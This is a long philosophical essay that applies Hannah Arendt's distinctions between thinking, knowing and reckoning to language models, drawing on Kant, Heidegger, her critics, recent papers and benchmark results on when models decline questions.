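# Hannah Arendt on thinking and knowing, and whether machines think

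## Kant's reason and intellect, and what Arendt made of them

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) was a German-born political theorist who fled Germany in 1933 and settled in New York in 1941, where she wrote *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) and *The Human Condition* (1958). In her last years she turned from politics to the mind, and argued that thinking, which aims at meaning, is a different activity from knowing, which aims at truth.

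Two things led her there. One was the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, in whom she found an absence of thinking rather than deep wickedness. The other was a doubt from *The Human Condition*, her study of labor, work and political action. Philosophers had always looked at the active life from the standpoint of contemplation, and they had treated thinking as a means to something else. For Plato it opened the mind's eye to truth, in the Middle Ages it led to the vision of God, and in the modern age it served science. In the typescript introduction that opens the critical edition of *The Life of the Mind* (Arendt, 2024), she asks what we are "doing" when we do nothing but think. To answer that, she needed to describe thinking without treating it as a means to something else.

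### The texts

The first published version is a lecture, "Thinking and Moral Considerations", which the journal *Social Research* printed in autumn 1971. Arendt expanded the material for the Gifford Lectures at the University of Aberdeen, an appointment she was the first woman to hold, according to the Gifford Lectures' *Hannah Arendt*. The 1973 series dealt with thinking and the 1974 series with the will. She planned to add a part on judging. Its title page was in her typewriter when she died of a heart attack in December 1975, according to *Hannah Arendt's thinking continues to be illuminating*, Radboud University's interview with her recent editor Wout Cornelissen.

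Arendt's friend and literary executor, the writer Mary McCarthy, edited the unfinished manuscript. *The New Yorker* began printing the part on thinking on November 21, 1977, according to the Contemporary Thinkers bibliography, and the two-volume book followed in 1978. It included extracts from Arendt's lectures on Kant in place of the missing part. A fuller text of those lectures came out in 1982.

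McCarthy's editing matters to anyone who relies on Arendt's exact words. Cornelissen says that McCarthy cut sentences that seemed repetitive and "Englished" Arendt's English. Schmidt (2020), in *De-Centering Arendt*, found that McCarthy's text differs from the manuscript in tone, sentence structure, vocabulary and sometimes content, and regretted the loss of the manuscript's halting, restarting rhythm. In 2024 Cornelissen, Thomas Bartscherer and Anne Eusterschulte published the critical edition, which is based on the typescripts. It adds a text on thinking from 1969–1970, a draft of the 1971 lecture, the Gifford syllabuses, seminar notes and examination questions. Most of Arendt's critics so far have worked from McCarthy's text.

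### What Kant separated

Arendt took her distinction from Immanuel Kant, who in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) distinguishes *Verstand* from *Vernunft*. English translators usually render these as "understanding" and "reason". Arendt considers "understanding" a mistranslation because Kant used *Verstand* for the Latin *intellectus*, so she writes "intellect" instead.

The intellect is the faculty we use to know what the senses give us. Someone sees the sun shining on a stone, later feels that the stone is warm, and judges that the sun warmed it. The senses supplied the light and the warmth, and the intellect supplied the concept of a cause. Further observation can confirm the judgment or overturn it.

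Reason is the faculty we use to keep asking for further causes. The sun's heat has a cause too, and so does that cause, and a person who follows the series back will sooner or later ask whether it had a beginning. No observation could settle this, because nobody can perceive the world as a whole. Kant printed a proof that the world began in time beside a proof that it did not, and each looked sound. The questions he cared about most were of this kind: whether God exists, whether the will is free, and whether the soul is immortal. We cannot stop asking these questions even though we cannot know the answers, a predicament Arendt calls the "scandal of reason" in *The Life of the Mind*. Kant concluded that he had to deny knowledge in such matters to make room for faith.

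### What Arendt changed

Arendt revises Kant's distinction in barely two pages. She begins by assigning knowing to the intellect and thinking to reason. Knowing is concerned with cognition, whose standard is truth, while thinking is concerned with meaning.

Arendt then widens the range of thinking. Kant had justified reason's going beyond what can be known by the importance of its subjects, which were God, freedom and immortality. In Arendt's view, he therefore didn't see how far he had freed reason, since people reflect on nearly everything that happens to them, including things they know perfectly well. She concludes that Kant misunderstood his own achievement, because he had made room for thought rather than faith and had separated knowledge from thinking without denying knowledge.

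Arendt accepts certainty and evidence as the right tests for knowledge. But Kant and his successors kept demanding them of thinking as well, and she argues that this is why they paid so little attention to thinking as an activity. If thinking has a right to go beyond knowledge, its concern must differ from the intellect's. This leads to the claim on which the whole book rests, that "truth and meaning are not the same."

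Arendt's conclusion doesn't follow from Kant's ultimate questions alone. Nobody can know whether the soul is immortal, but people who ask may still want the truth. A dying man who wonders whether death is the end probably wants to know whether it is. Arendt's extension of thinking beyond these questions supports her conclusion more than she acknowledges. If people keep thinking about things they already know, they cannot be looking for missing knowledge.

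### One death, two questions

A man of sixty collapses and dies at home, and his daughter asks the doctor what caused his death. The doctor orders an autopsy, finds a ruptured aorta and writes it on the death certificate. That question is settled. Another pathologist could check the answer, a registry can store it, and researchers can add it to the statistics on aortic disease.

The daughter knows that her father is dead, but she also asks what his death means. She may be asking what she was to him, or how to regard a quarrel that they will now never finish. Even a better death certificate would not help her answer. Nobody else can do this thinking for her, and she may reach a view in the spring and have to begin again in the autumn.

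Arendt distinguishes thinking from knowing in much the same way, in a passage that the sociologist Liah Greenfeld (2017) quotes at length in *The Life of the Mind of Hannah Arendt*. When we think, we take for granted that a thing exists and ask what it means for it to be. Truth, by contrast, is what we cannot help admitting once we have seen the evidence or followed the proof. Knowing leaves a growing store of knowledge, but thinking does not, so the insights of wise people never end the need for it. In the 1971 lecture, Arendt borrows Kant's remark that the mind has a "natural aversion" to accepting its own results as solid axioms.

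Which kind a question is depends on what would make the speaker stop asking it, not on its wording. "What does his death mean?" can be a request for information if the speaker wants to know what will happen to the mortgage.

The Hungarian philosopher Ágnes Heller, in *Open Letter to Hannah Arendt on Thinking*, gives a related example, the moment in childhood when we grasp that we are going to die. We know this with certainty, and we then try to find some meaning in it. Heller uses the example against Arendt, to show that thinking depends on knowing ("Zero knowledge equals zero thinking"). Arendt can accept this, because her own claim that we reflect on things we know requires it. In her account, knowing also depends on thinking, though the two have different aims. She suspects that people who lost the appetite for meaning would also lose the ability to ask questions that science can answer.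 Cantero (2021), in *Verdad y significado en La vida del espíritu, de H. Arendt*, emphasizes this second dependence, reading reason as a precondition of the intellect that keeps it from settling into dogma.

### The basic fallacy

What Arendt calls the basic fallacy is interpreting meaning on the model of truth. She thinks this error comes before all the particular errors of metaphysics. The daughter would commit it if she decided that her father's death had a single correct meaning that a good enough argument could prove to everyone. A philosopher commits it by turning a train of thought into a doctrine and expecting people to accept it as they would a theorem.

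Arendt's main example is German idealism. Kant had freed his successors to speculate. According to Arendt, Hegel and his contemporaries used that freedom to build systems, and sincerely believed that their speculations were valid in the same way as the results of cognition. Hegel's original title for the *Phenomenology of Mind* (1807) was "Science of the Experience of Consciousness". The charge fits him well enough, since he said openly that he wanted philosophy to stop being the love of wisdom and become actual knowledge.

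Her other target is Martin Heidegger, once her teacher. In *Being and Time* (1927), he set out to raise the question of the meaning of Being, and he later wrote that "meaning of Being" and "truth of Being" mean the same thing. Her charge is weaker here, because by truth Heidegger meant something like disclosure, a thing's coming into view, and not a statement that matches the facts. In that sense, his equation need not reduce meaning to a checkable result.

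Heller's more general complaint is that Arendt accepts the metaphysicians' and positivists' idea that truth is whatever is certain and compels assent, then argues against it as if there were no other idea of truth. Heller adds that the sentence "truth and meaning are not the same" is itself a product of Arendt's thinking, and that Arendt plainly wants readers to accept it as true. Heller is right that this contradicts the strictest version of the distinction, on which thinking leaves no results behind. The objection does less to undermine the weaker claim that a question of meaning stays open even after someone has given a true answer.

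### How much of this is Kant

Kant's text supports Arendt's division between a reason that thinks and an intellect that knows less than she suggests. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he calls the intellect a faculty of thinking (A69/B94). He also distinguishes thinking an object from knowing it (B146), but not in the way Arendt does. Thinking an object requires only a concept that does not contradict itself, while knowing it also requires something that the senses can supply. Thinking is thus part of knowing for Kant, whereas Arendt makes it a separate activity. Heller adds that Arendt's favorite Kantian maxims (think for yourself, think in the place of others, think consistently) are maxims of the common *Verstand*, or intellect, which on Arendt's account knows and does not think.

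Kant also does not define reason's concern as meaning. Arendt admits that he never drew this consequence, and that the history of philosophy contains no clear line between thinking and knowing. She also notices that he tends to say "purpose" or "intention" where she would say "meaning". But she treats one sentence, in which he says that pure reason is occupied with nothing but itself, as his real view. Greenfeld finds this exasperating. If even the discoverer of the distinction did not believe that he thought in this way, it is hard to see what his authority proves. Thomas Bartscherer, a much friendlier reader, has a similar worry about her method. She likes to build on stray remarks, in Kant's case some notes that he never published, and Bartscherer asks why these should outweigh everything else an author wrote.

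Arendt's distinction can survive without Kant. He contributes one idea worth keeping, that a question isn't pointless just because no evidence could settle it. The rest of the case for the distinction has to come from examples like the daughter's. But Arendt presents the difference between truth and meaning as a necessary consequence of Kant's distinction, and if it isn't, she needs an independent account of meaning. Greenfeld says she has none, because she defines meaning as what thinking searches for and thinking as the appetite for meaning. Greenfeld guesses that by "meaning" Arendt mostly intends the ultimate purpose of life, a question that a committed believer and a committed atheist can each answer easily.

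The circle is real, but Arendt offers three signs that let us recognize thinking before we know what meaning is. Thinking has no aim outside itself, it leaves no result that others can build on, and it has to start again each time. These signs are rough, but they describe what the daughter is doing better than any question about the purpose of the universe would.

### An experience, not a mechanism

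Greenfeld also denies that anyone can separate the two quests, even as stages of one process, because the meanings we assign to things already shape what we perceive. This may well be correct as an account of how minds work, and it points to a larger objection, that Arendt has no such account.

The political theorist Sheldon Wolin, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in October 1978, remarked that Arendt barely acknowledged the philosophy of mind, treated Freud as taboo and showed no familiarity with contemporary linguistics. He concluded that the book looks like an inquiry into how the mind operates but is really a work of self-clarification, in which Arendt searches for the right terms for her own form of life. Greenfeld is harsher and calls it a history of certain ideas in philosophy, with nothing in it about how we think. The index to the volume on thinking partly supports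 these criticisms, with 62 entries for Kant, 24 for Heidegger, and one each for Locke and Hume.

Arendt's reply, as far as she gives one, is in the 1971 lecture, where she says that "we have to trace experiences rather than doctrines." Ordinary people think but don't write books about it, and professional philosophers recorded their conclusions but seldom what it was like to reach them. So she searches the old philosophical systems for traces of the thinking that produced them. In an example Bartscherer gives, she picks out a remark of Hegel's that compares the true to a drunken revel, in which every thought dissolves as soon as it separates from the rest. She takes this for Hegel's direct report of what speculative thinking was like. Bartscherer wonders, fairly, whether she keeps finding the same experience in such different authors because she brings it to them herself.

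The reply answers Wolin and Greenfeld, but a description of an experience can be accurate without explaining the mechanism behind it. Arendt does not say what has to happen in a brain, or in anything else, for thinking to occur, so nobody can use her account to tell whether something thinks by examining its parts. She describes thinking from the inside, as a silent dialogue with oneself, and the main witness to that dialogue is the person having it.

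In the Radboud University interview, Cornelissen says that Arendt's distinction between thinking and cognition can help clarify several debates, including the one about artificial intelligence. Few writers have yet applied it directly to language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that developers train to predict text. They split an enormous body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the network assign a probability to every possible next token. At each point, a training algorithm shifts the values slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and problems in fields such as mathematics and programming where software can check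 the result. To produce text, the model computes the probabilities for the next token, a program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Many current models write out reasoning this way before answering. Is any of this thinking in Arendt's sense, or knowing, or logical reckoning, the third activity, to which she assigned the electronic computers of the 1950s?

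## Whether language models compute or know

### Three activities of the mind

Arendt separated thinking from knowing years before *The Life of the Mind*, and the earlier version includes a third activity. She draws the distinction in section 23 of *The Human Condition* (Arendt, 1958), while discussing works of art. She writes that art has its source in thought, and that thought is different from cognition, her word for knowing.

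For Arendt, cognition always has a definite aim, which may be set by practical need or "idle curiosity", and it ends once the inquirer reaches that aim. If it yields nothing, it has failed, like a carpenter who makes a two-legged table. She thinks cognition does basically the same job in a laboratory as in a workshop, and that scientists add their results to the lasting world of made things just as carpenters add tables. As in her later book, thought has no outside aim and no results. Even a philosophical system is not strictly a product of thought, because the philosopher had to interrupt the thinking to write it down.

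The third activity is logical reasoning. Arendt lists three forms of it: deducing from axioms, bringing a particular case under a general rule, and drawing consistent chains of conclusions. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes called this "reckoning with consequences", which can be shortened to "reckoning".

In *Vita activa oder Vom tätigen Leben*, her own German version of *The Human Condition*, Arendt adds a criterion that the English lacks. Thinking needs living experience to start and cognition needs an object given beforehand, but reasoning needs neither. Someone who hears that every member of a club pays dues and that Ruth is a member can conclude that Ruth pays dues without having met her or seen the club. To find out whether she really is a member, he would have to go and look.

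Arendt had worried about reasoning's independence from experience since *The Origins of Totalitarianism*. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, points out that she used logical deduction in that book to explain how ideologies work. A believer deduces every event from a single premise and learns nothing from what happens, because the deduction can continue without experience.

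Her distinction between reckoning and knowing isn't firm, however. In the German text, reasoning is the work of the *Verstand*, which she later made the faculty of knowing when she adopted Kant's distinction.

### The argument about electronic machines

Arendt brings in the computers of the 1950s to settle a dispute about human beings. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning is "brain power", a natural force much like the labor power of the body. Intelligence tests measure it as other devices measure bodily strength. Its laws compel us as our bodily needs do, and a healthy brain cannot refuse to admit that two and two equal four.
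2. The new electronic machines have far more of this power than we have. They break every operation into its simplest motions, as the division of labor does in a factory, and they win by speed. A machine that adds fast enough can do without multiplication.
3. If human beings were simply the animals with superior brain power, these machines would be *homunculi*, artificial little men.
4. They are nothing of the sort. Like all machines, they replace and improve human labor power.
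5. So brain power is not what makes us human, and the modern age was wrong to believe with Hobbes that reckoning is our highest capacity.

Near the end of the book, she concludes that once thought became "reckoning with consequences", it was a mere function of the brain, and electronic instruments turned out to perform it "much better than we ever could." On this account, philosophers had reduced thought to reckoning long before engineers built machines to do it.

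The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which Arendt asserts without defending. Anyone who suspects that a clever enough machine might be a sort of person will deny it. Hobbes could also object to the third step. A machine is not an animal, so defining human beings as the reasoning animals doesn't make it human, however well it reasons. A capacity also doesn't become lower in rank because a machine surpasses us in it. If an engine composed better fugues than Bach, composing fugues would not become a lowly occupation. Arendt's real reason for ranking reasoning low is the first step, its likeness to labor, and she could have argued for that without mentioning computers.

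She is more cautious in *The Conquest of Space and the Stature of Man*, a 1963 essay that *The New Atlantis* reprinted in 2007. She writes that "electronic brains" need not perplex people who can distinguish the human mind from the intellect needed to play chess well. She considers what IQ tests measure indispensable to the mind, but says it otherwise has hardly anything to do with the mind's quality. Arendt returns to Hobbes's phrase in the introduction to *The Life of the Mind*, but there she is discussing Descartes and his faith in mathematics, not machines.

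### From calculators to language models

The machines Arendt knew followed procedures that programmers had written out. A calculator given 17 times 24 runs a procedure that guarantees the answer, 408. A language model also runs on arithmetic, though far more of it, so her second step still holds for the hardware. But nobody gave the model axioms, and its arithmetic produces probabilities for the next token rather than a derivation of the answer. The question does not logically entail the token that follows.

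Language models also fail the German criterion for reasoning. Reckoning can start from any premises, but a model with no text to learn from produces noise. That text records what other people saw, found out and thought. Unlike the calculators of the 1950s, the model therefore depends on knowing and thinking, the two activities that Arendt contrasts with reckoning.

The reasoning text that many models write before answering looks more like what she had in mind, since it often sets out premises and draws conclusions in order. Models can deduce in this way, with varying reliability, but they do it by predicting tokens, as they do with all their text, and they can make a false step that no calculator would make. They also lack the compulsion Arendt describes. A person who sees that two and two equal four can't help admitting it, whereas a model only gives "four" an overwhelmingly high probability.

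Language models run on chips that only compute, but that fact does little to settle whether the models know anything. Described at the same level, a human brain only passes electrical and chemical signals. Arendt traces the laws of logic to the structure of the brain, but she doesn't conclude that people can only reckon.

### Whether a model knows

If language models do more than reckon, do they know anything? Arendt's tests for knowing are fairly undemanding. Knowing has a definite aim, its result can be checked and stored, and its object is given in a world people share. In *The Life of the Mind*, Arendt adds that the criterion for knowing is evidence, and calls science an "enormously refined prolongation of common-sense reasoning." These tests don't include an inner dialogue, which she reserves for thinking.

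The simplest case for saying that models know things comes from factual questions. A model asked which country lies south of Rwanda will answer "Burundi". The question has a definite end, an atlas confirms the answer, and the model can give it again later.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London uses the example to argue for the opposite conclusion. Alice puts the question to her friend Bob and then to a chatbot, and both give the same answer, but Shanahan argues that only Bob knows it. Alice has really asked the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of written English. Knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow certain words is not knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowing any fact about twinkling. Shanahan allows that a model stores knowledge, but so does an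 encyclopedia, and nobody who says that Wikipedia knew the answer means it literally. He also argues that the model can't check its words against anything outside its text.

Arendt separates the activity of knowing from its results. The results belong to the world, and every civilization keeps a store of them. In her terms, a trained model is at least a new kind of store. This doesn't settle whether the model also performs the activity of knowing, but a bare model that completes a sentence about Rwanda probably doesn't, because it hasn't inquired into anything.

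Shanahan was writing about the question-answering systems of 2022, and he distinguished the bare model from the system built around it. He saw no confusion in the idea that a whole system might have beliefs, although it would have to be more than a simple conversational agent, as many current systems are. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to find out why its payroll program crashes every February. The agent reads the code, tests whether the leap-year rule is the cause, finds that it isn't, and tries something else until the crash stops. This inquiry has an aim, an object that the company's staff can also inspect, and a result that anyone can test. It seems to meet Arendt's criteria for knowing, except that somebody else set the aim.

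### The case against

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) would not accept this. Their *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* describes text generation as a random walk through a vast network of possible next words. The walk is not directed toward truth, so an apparent conclusion is only the point where a path ends. The paper divides human judgment into seven stages (grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value) and finds a "fault line" between people and models at each. In their view, search tools and external memory do not close the gap, but make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing."

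Describing a model's output as a random walk proves less than Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest. The description fits any process that puts out words one at a time with some variation, including a person dictating a letter. The important question is where the probabilities come from. They say that a model's output is grounded only when those probabilities happen to coincide with the facts, or when something outside the model constrains them. But "Burundi" is the likely word because people wrote it after others had been there and drawn maps, and training rewarded the model for predicting what they wrote. This gives the model secondhand contact with the world, which is also how most people who know where Burundi is learned it.

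Several of the fault lines also bear on a question other than whether models know. A model may well lack lived experience, motives and values, but in the German version of her book, Arendt requires living experience for thinking and only a given object for cognition. On her terms, the serious objection is about grounding. It is strong against a model answering from memory but much weaker against an agent that can run a program and see whether it crashes.

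Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a condition they call "Epistemia," in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating a claim. They hold that it persists even when every answer is accurate, because the user receives a conclusion without having judged anything. This is a fair worry about users, but it doesn't show that the system lacks knowledge. A patient who accepts a good doctor's diagnosis is in much the same position, even though the doctor knows what is wrong.

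### Guessing when the answer is missing

The objection from metacognition, the monitoring of one's own knowledge, is the easiest to test. A person who doesn't know can say so, but according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, a model cannot: "Humans can refrain from judging; LLMs must predict." They regard a model's statement that it is unsure as another likely phrase, not a signal of its actual state.

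Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a relevant test called AA-Omniscience. At its launch in 2025, the test had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and a model could decline to answer. The main score added a point for a right answer, subtracted one for a wrong answer and counted a refusal as zero. The firm also reports what it calls the hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

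The rates in autumn 2026 varied widely. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11 percent at high effort, and its Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 percent.

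A low rate of wrong answers does not by itself show that a model can tell what it knows, because a model that declined every question would score zero. But a model that would be right half the time and declines at random would have to decline about 92 percent of the questions to bring its rate down to 4 percent, and it would then get only about 4 percent of the whole test right. Unless Argon declines close to that many questions, random refusal cannot explain its figure, and it must be more likely to decline questions it would get wrong.

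All four models produce text by predicting tokens, so a range from 4 to 59 percent is hard to reconcile with a structural inability to withhold an answer. A refusal is itself a prediction, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply, but a person who says "I don't know" is also saying something, and we judge the remark by whether it comes at the right moments. Their description fits the models at the upper end better. When a model usually invents an answer where it has none, the user can learn very little from its confident tone, even though many of its answers are true.

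### A proof nobody doubts

Arendt's categories are hardest to apply in mathematics, even though it seems to be the subject that best suits her view of machines. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version followed a day later in Lean, a language in which a small program can check that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI published both versions on October 26. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

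Some of what Arendt says about mathematics suggests that this is reckoning rather than knowing. Her example of the brain's compulsion is a sum. In the introduction to *The Life of the Mind*, she calls mathematics the non-empirical science par excellence, in which the mind "appears to play only with itself." Such play has no object given in the world, which was the criterion she gave in German for reasoning.

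In other passages, Arendt seems to treat mathematics as a form of knowing. In the essay *Truth and Politics* (1967), she follows the modern habit of classing mathematical and scientific truth together as "rational" truth, in contrast to truth about facts and events. Cornelissen notes that *The Life of the Mind* also distinguishes two kinds of compelling truth, truths of reasoning and truths of fact, and that cognition seeks both. By that account, someone who proves a theorem has come to know something.

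Arendt never reconciles the two, but the case of the proof suggests a way to. Her description of reasoning fits the checking of a proof almost perfectly. The Lean program applies fixed rules to each line, and those rules determine the verdict. Finding a proof is different, because at every point a mathematician could validly write countless next lines, and logic doesn't determine which of them will lead to a proof. Logic compels assent only when someone reads the finished argument. The models' search for the proof had a definite aim and ended when they reached it, and its result can be tested and built on. By those criteria it was cognition. Its object, the conjecture, is about as public as a thing made of thought can be, because mathematicians have published it and worked on it for 35 years.

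So the checking was reckoning, and the search can reasonably be called knowing. In the 1963 essay, however, Arendt was untroubled by machines that outplay us at checkers but alarmed by scientists' statements that computers could do "what a human brain cannot comprehend." She insisted that comprehension is a function of the mind and "never the automatic result of brain power." A Lean check can establish that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. Even if nobody ever did, the theorem would still be correct and people could still use it. Arendt would have to call that knowledge, and she would also find it disturbing.

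### Where the questions come from

The remaining mark of knowing is that it has a definite aim. Arendt suspected that people without an appetite for meaning would also stop asking answerable questions. She argues in section 8 of *The Life of the Mind* that inquiry has to start from a decision about what is worth knowing, and that "this decision cannot be scientific." If she is right, a machine that knows without thinking must get its questions from somebody who thinks.

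Arendt's claim is about people and the civilizations they build, and it doesn't imply that each act of knowing requires an act of thinking. A laboratory technician who measures the potassium in a blood sample knows the result, even if she has never wondered what health is for. She got the question from a doctor, just as graduate students get theirs from supervisors and most scientists get theirs from the previous generation. Taking a question from someone else therefore doesn't prevent a technician or a machine from knowing the answer.

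Arendt's own evidence makes the stronger claim, that answerable questions would disappear altogether, doubtful. In *The Human Condition* she allows that practical needs set the aims of cognition, and someone with a leaking roof will ask where the water is coming in without any appetite for meaning. A machine with a task to finish can generate thousands of such questions, as the payroll agent did.

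But practical need doesn't explain why the local smoothing conjecture stood out. Mathematicians cared how waves behave and saw how much else depended on the answer. No formal proof contains their reasons for caring. A program that applied Lean's rules at random would produce true theorems for as long as it ran, but hardly any would be worth reading. A model trained on what mathematicians write can learn to rank problems much as they do, and may come to propose good new ones, but it would still have learned what makes a problem good from people who already cared about the answers.

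## Whether language models think

Heller complains that Arendt never says what thinking is, only what it does. Arendt's approach is convenient for comparing people with machines, because it is easier to look for what an activity does than for its essence.

### What happens when someone thinks

Arendt describes thinking as a withdrawal from the world of appearances, which is everything that shows itself to our senses and to other people. A woman washing dishes withdraws when she stops with a plate in her hand and for a minute doesn't see the kitchen or hear the radio. Such ordinary absent-mindedness shows that philosophers aren't the only ones who withdraw. "All thinking demands a stop-and-think," Arendt writes, in a line that the psychologist Tania Zittoun singles out in *The wind of thinking* (2022). Because thinking involves this withdrawal, Arendt calls it "out of order" in the 1971 lecture.

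The woman is thinking about something outside the kitchen. In Arendt's account, imagination first removes the sensory presence of something she has experienced, such as her father's voice on the telephone, and then makes it present to her mind while it is absent. Only after this "de-sensing" can she go on to think about things that nobody has ever seen or heard, such as what forgiveness is.

Thinking about invisible things requires words, but no language has a separate vocabulary for them, so we borrow from the senses, as when we "weigh" a decision or "grasp" a point. Arendt argues that metaphor carries sense experience into thought and leads thought back to the world, so that the two never become separate realms. The only metaphor she can find for thinking itself is the sensation of being alive.

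Thinking also undoes its own results. Arendt compares it to the weaving of Penelope, the wife of Odysseus, who put off her suitors by secretly unpicking at night the shroud she had promised to finish. Thinking "undoes every morning what it has finished the night before," in a blogger's transcription of a 1970 lecture, *Hannah Arendt on Thought & Moral Propositions (1970)* (2023). Cornelissen points to a related image, in which a concept such as courage is a "frozen thought". Socrates thawed such concepts by asking people what they meant by them, usually without arriving at a definition.

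### Socrates and the fellow at home

For Arendt, thinking is a conversation in which I both ask and answer. I am one person among others, but when I am alone and thinking I become two partners, which she calls the two-in-one. She distinguishes solitude, in which I keep myself company, from loneliness, in which I am alone without even my own company.

Arendt draws mainly on Socrates. In Plato's *Gorgias*, he says that he would rather have his lyre out of tune and most people against him than, being one, be out of harmony with himself. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Thinking and Transcendence* (2014) presents this saying as the core of her view of thinking. Arendt points out that a single note can't be out of harmony with itself, so if Socrates can be, he isn't simply one. When he goes home, he finds a partner within himself who will question him about his day. He can walk away from an argument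 with anyone else, but he has to live with this partner, so he needs them to remain friends. He would also rather suffer wrong than do it, because someone who commits murder must live with a murderer for the rest of his life.

Cornelissen warns that the silent dialogue with oneself is only one of three kinds of thinking in Arendt's work. The others are "representative thinking", in which a person imagines how an issue looks from other people's positions, and "poetic thinking", in which a person recovers the experiences behind political words. Representative thinking may be the easiest of the three to imitate, since a language model can easily describe how a tenant, a landlord and a mayor would each see a rent freeze. *The Life of the Mind* is mostly about the silent dialogue, which is a harder test for a language model.

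### Does a thinker have to be mortal?

Katherine Davies's *Thinking the Human(ities) in the Age of AI* (October 2025) applies Arendt's distinction between thinking and knowing to chatbots. Davies begins with Aristotle's definition of humans as rational animals. If rationality means moving between general claims and particular cases, chatbots now seem to share it. She therefore turns to the other half of the definition, that humans are animals. Animals die, and Plato described philosophy as practice for dying.

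She continues that reasoning produces knowledge, which people can write down and store as data, but that the stored data leave out the person who did the reasoning and anything we cannot represent. For example, "nothing" becomes something as soon as we picture it, and anxiety, unlike fear of a bear, has no object. A chatbot supplied with every recordable fact would therefore still lack some of what exists.

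Davies draws on Arendt to argue that machines can produce knowledge, but that thinking is "an experience indelibly marked by the finitude of the thinker." The thinker chooses which matters are relevant and whether to act on what she knows. Because her time is short, spending it on one question shows that she finds that question worthwhile. For Davies, deciding what knowledge means remains a human task until chatbots can die, which includes knowing that they will die and weighing their pursuits accordingly.

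Limited time does give our choices weight, but the step from there to thinking is doubtful. A chess program with two minutes on its clock has to choose which moves to examine, and nobody would say that it reflects on the meaning of chess. Davies can answer that the program is unaware that it will end. But a woman who believed she would live forever could still lie awake wondering what she owed her brother. If Arendt is right that thinking never reaches a final result, even a real immortal would not run out of things to think about. Davies's argument requires that things matter to the thinker. Mortality is one reason things matter to us, but she doesn't show that it is the only possible one.

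Arendt's work partly supports the argument. In the closing chapters of *The Life of the Mind*, she treats our short stretch of time between past and future as a condition of all mental activity. But in a June 1968 notebook entry reported by Zittoun, she wrote that "the me that thinks is ageless", because time does not exist in the experience of thinking. Her 1971 lecture mentions death mostly to describe how philosophers look to outsiders, as people in pursuit of death. Davies also puts thinking, willing and judging together, while Arendt assigns decisions about what to do to the will and, according to the Contemporary Thinkers abstract of her essay, holds that the three cannot be derived from one another.

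The rest of Davies's argument is closer to Heidegger. *Being and Time* contrasts fear with anxiety, and holds that people make their lives their own by facing death. Davies also draws on the French phenomenologist Emmanuel Levinas before she reaches Arendt. Heidegger's and Arendt's views are hard to separate, though. Parekh (1981), in *Philosophy and the Quest for Meaning*, likens Arendt's distinction to Heidegger's between calculative and meditative thinking, and Heller calls the volume on thinking her "most Heideggerian book". Berkowitz (2021), in *Thinking is Out of Order*, quotes an essay in which Bartscherer says that even the phrase "out of order" echoes Heidegger. Bartscherer adds that Arendt rejected Heidegger's division between the few who think and the many who don't, and expected thinking of every sane person. But Davies, not Arendt, makes awareness of one's own death a test of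 thinking.

### A speaker with somewhere to live

Peter Levine of Tufts University draws on the same tradition more promisingly in *the worlds we can lose when intelligence becomes artificial* (2026). He takes from Heidegger and Arendt the idea that people always find themselves in a world, meaning surroundings that other people have made and cared about, that resist our wishes, and that outlast us. What someone says helps us understand the world she inhabits, even if she is mistaken or lying. Because she can suffer, her words also call for our compassion. In Levine's view, a language model's answer reflects no particular perspective: "We can attend to the words but not to the speaker."

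When a widow says the house is too quiet, we learn something about the house and about her. A model's remark that a house can feel quiet after a death may be true and even consoling, but it isn't based on any house the model has lived in. Shanahan made a similar point in 2022, when he denied that a simple chatbot inhabits the world human speakers share.

Levine is writing about speech, but his point also bears on thinking, because withdrawal requires a world to withdraw from. The woman at the sink withdraws from her kitchen for a minute and then returns to it, while a model that only exchanges text has no such surroundings. An agent that repairs a payroll program does have surroundings of a kind, since its repairs can fail and its mistakes can harm the staff. On Levine's account, it would still lack a body that can suffer and a life among the people it affects.

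### Reasoning text, feature by feature

The text that models write before answering looks much more like Arendt's inner dialogue than a chatbot's reply does. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) calls it an inner monologue and likens it to what people report when they reflect on their own thoughts and feelings. According to a study summarized in *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, such text contains conflicting perspectives, questions followed by answers, and a shift to "we". Strengthening or weakening these conversational features also changed how often the model checked its work.

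Being written down does not disqualify the dialogue as thinking. Arendt kept what she called a thinking diary from 1950 to 1973, and Zittoun suggests that it was part of her inner dialogue, not just a record of it. Everything a text-only model writes about is absent. But the model has not de-sensed anything, because it receives words from which other people have already removed the sights and sounds. It also uses metaphors fluently, but it can call grief heavy without ever having carried anything.

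Models also differ from Penelope in what they undo. Their reasoning text is full of reversals, in which a model drops one approach and tries another, but these reversals correct work that went wrong, while Penelope unpicked good work. Models do start afresh in each new conversation unless the system around them supplies notes from earlier ones, but that is forgetting earlier work rather than undoing it.

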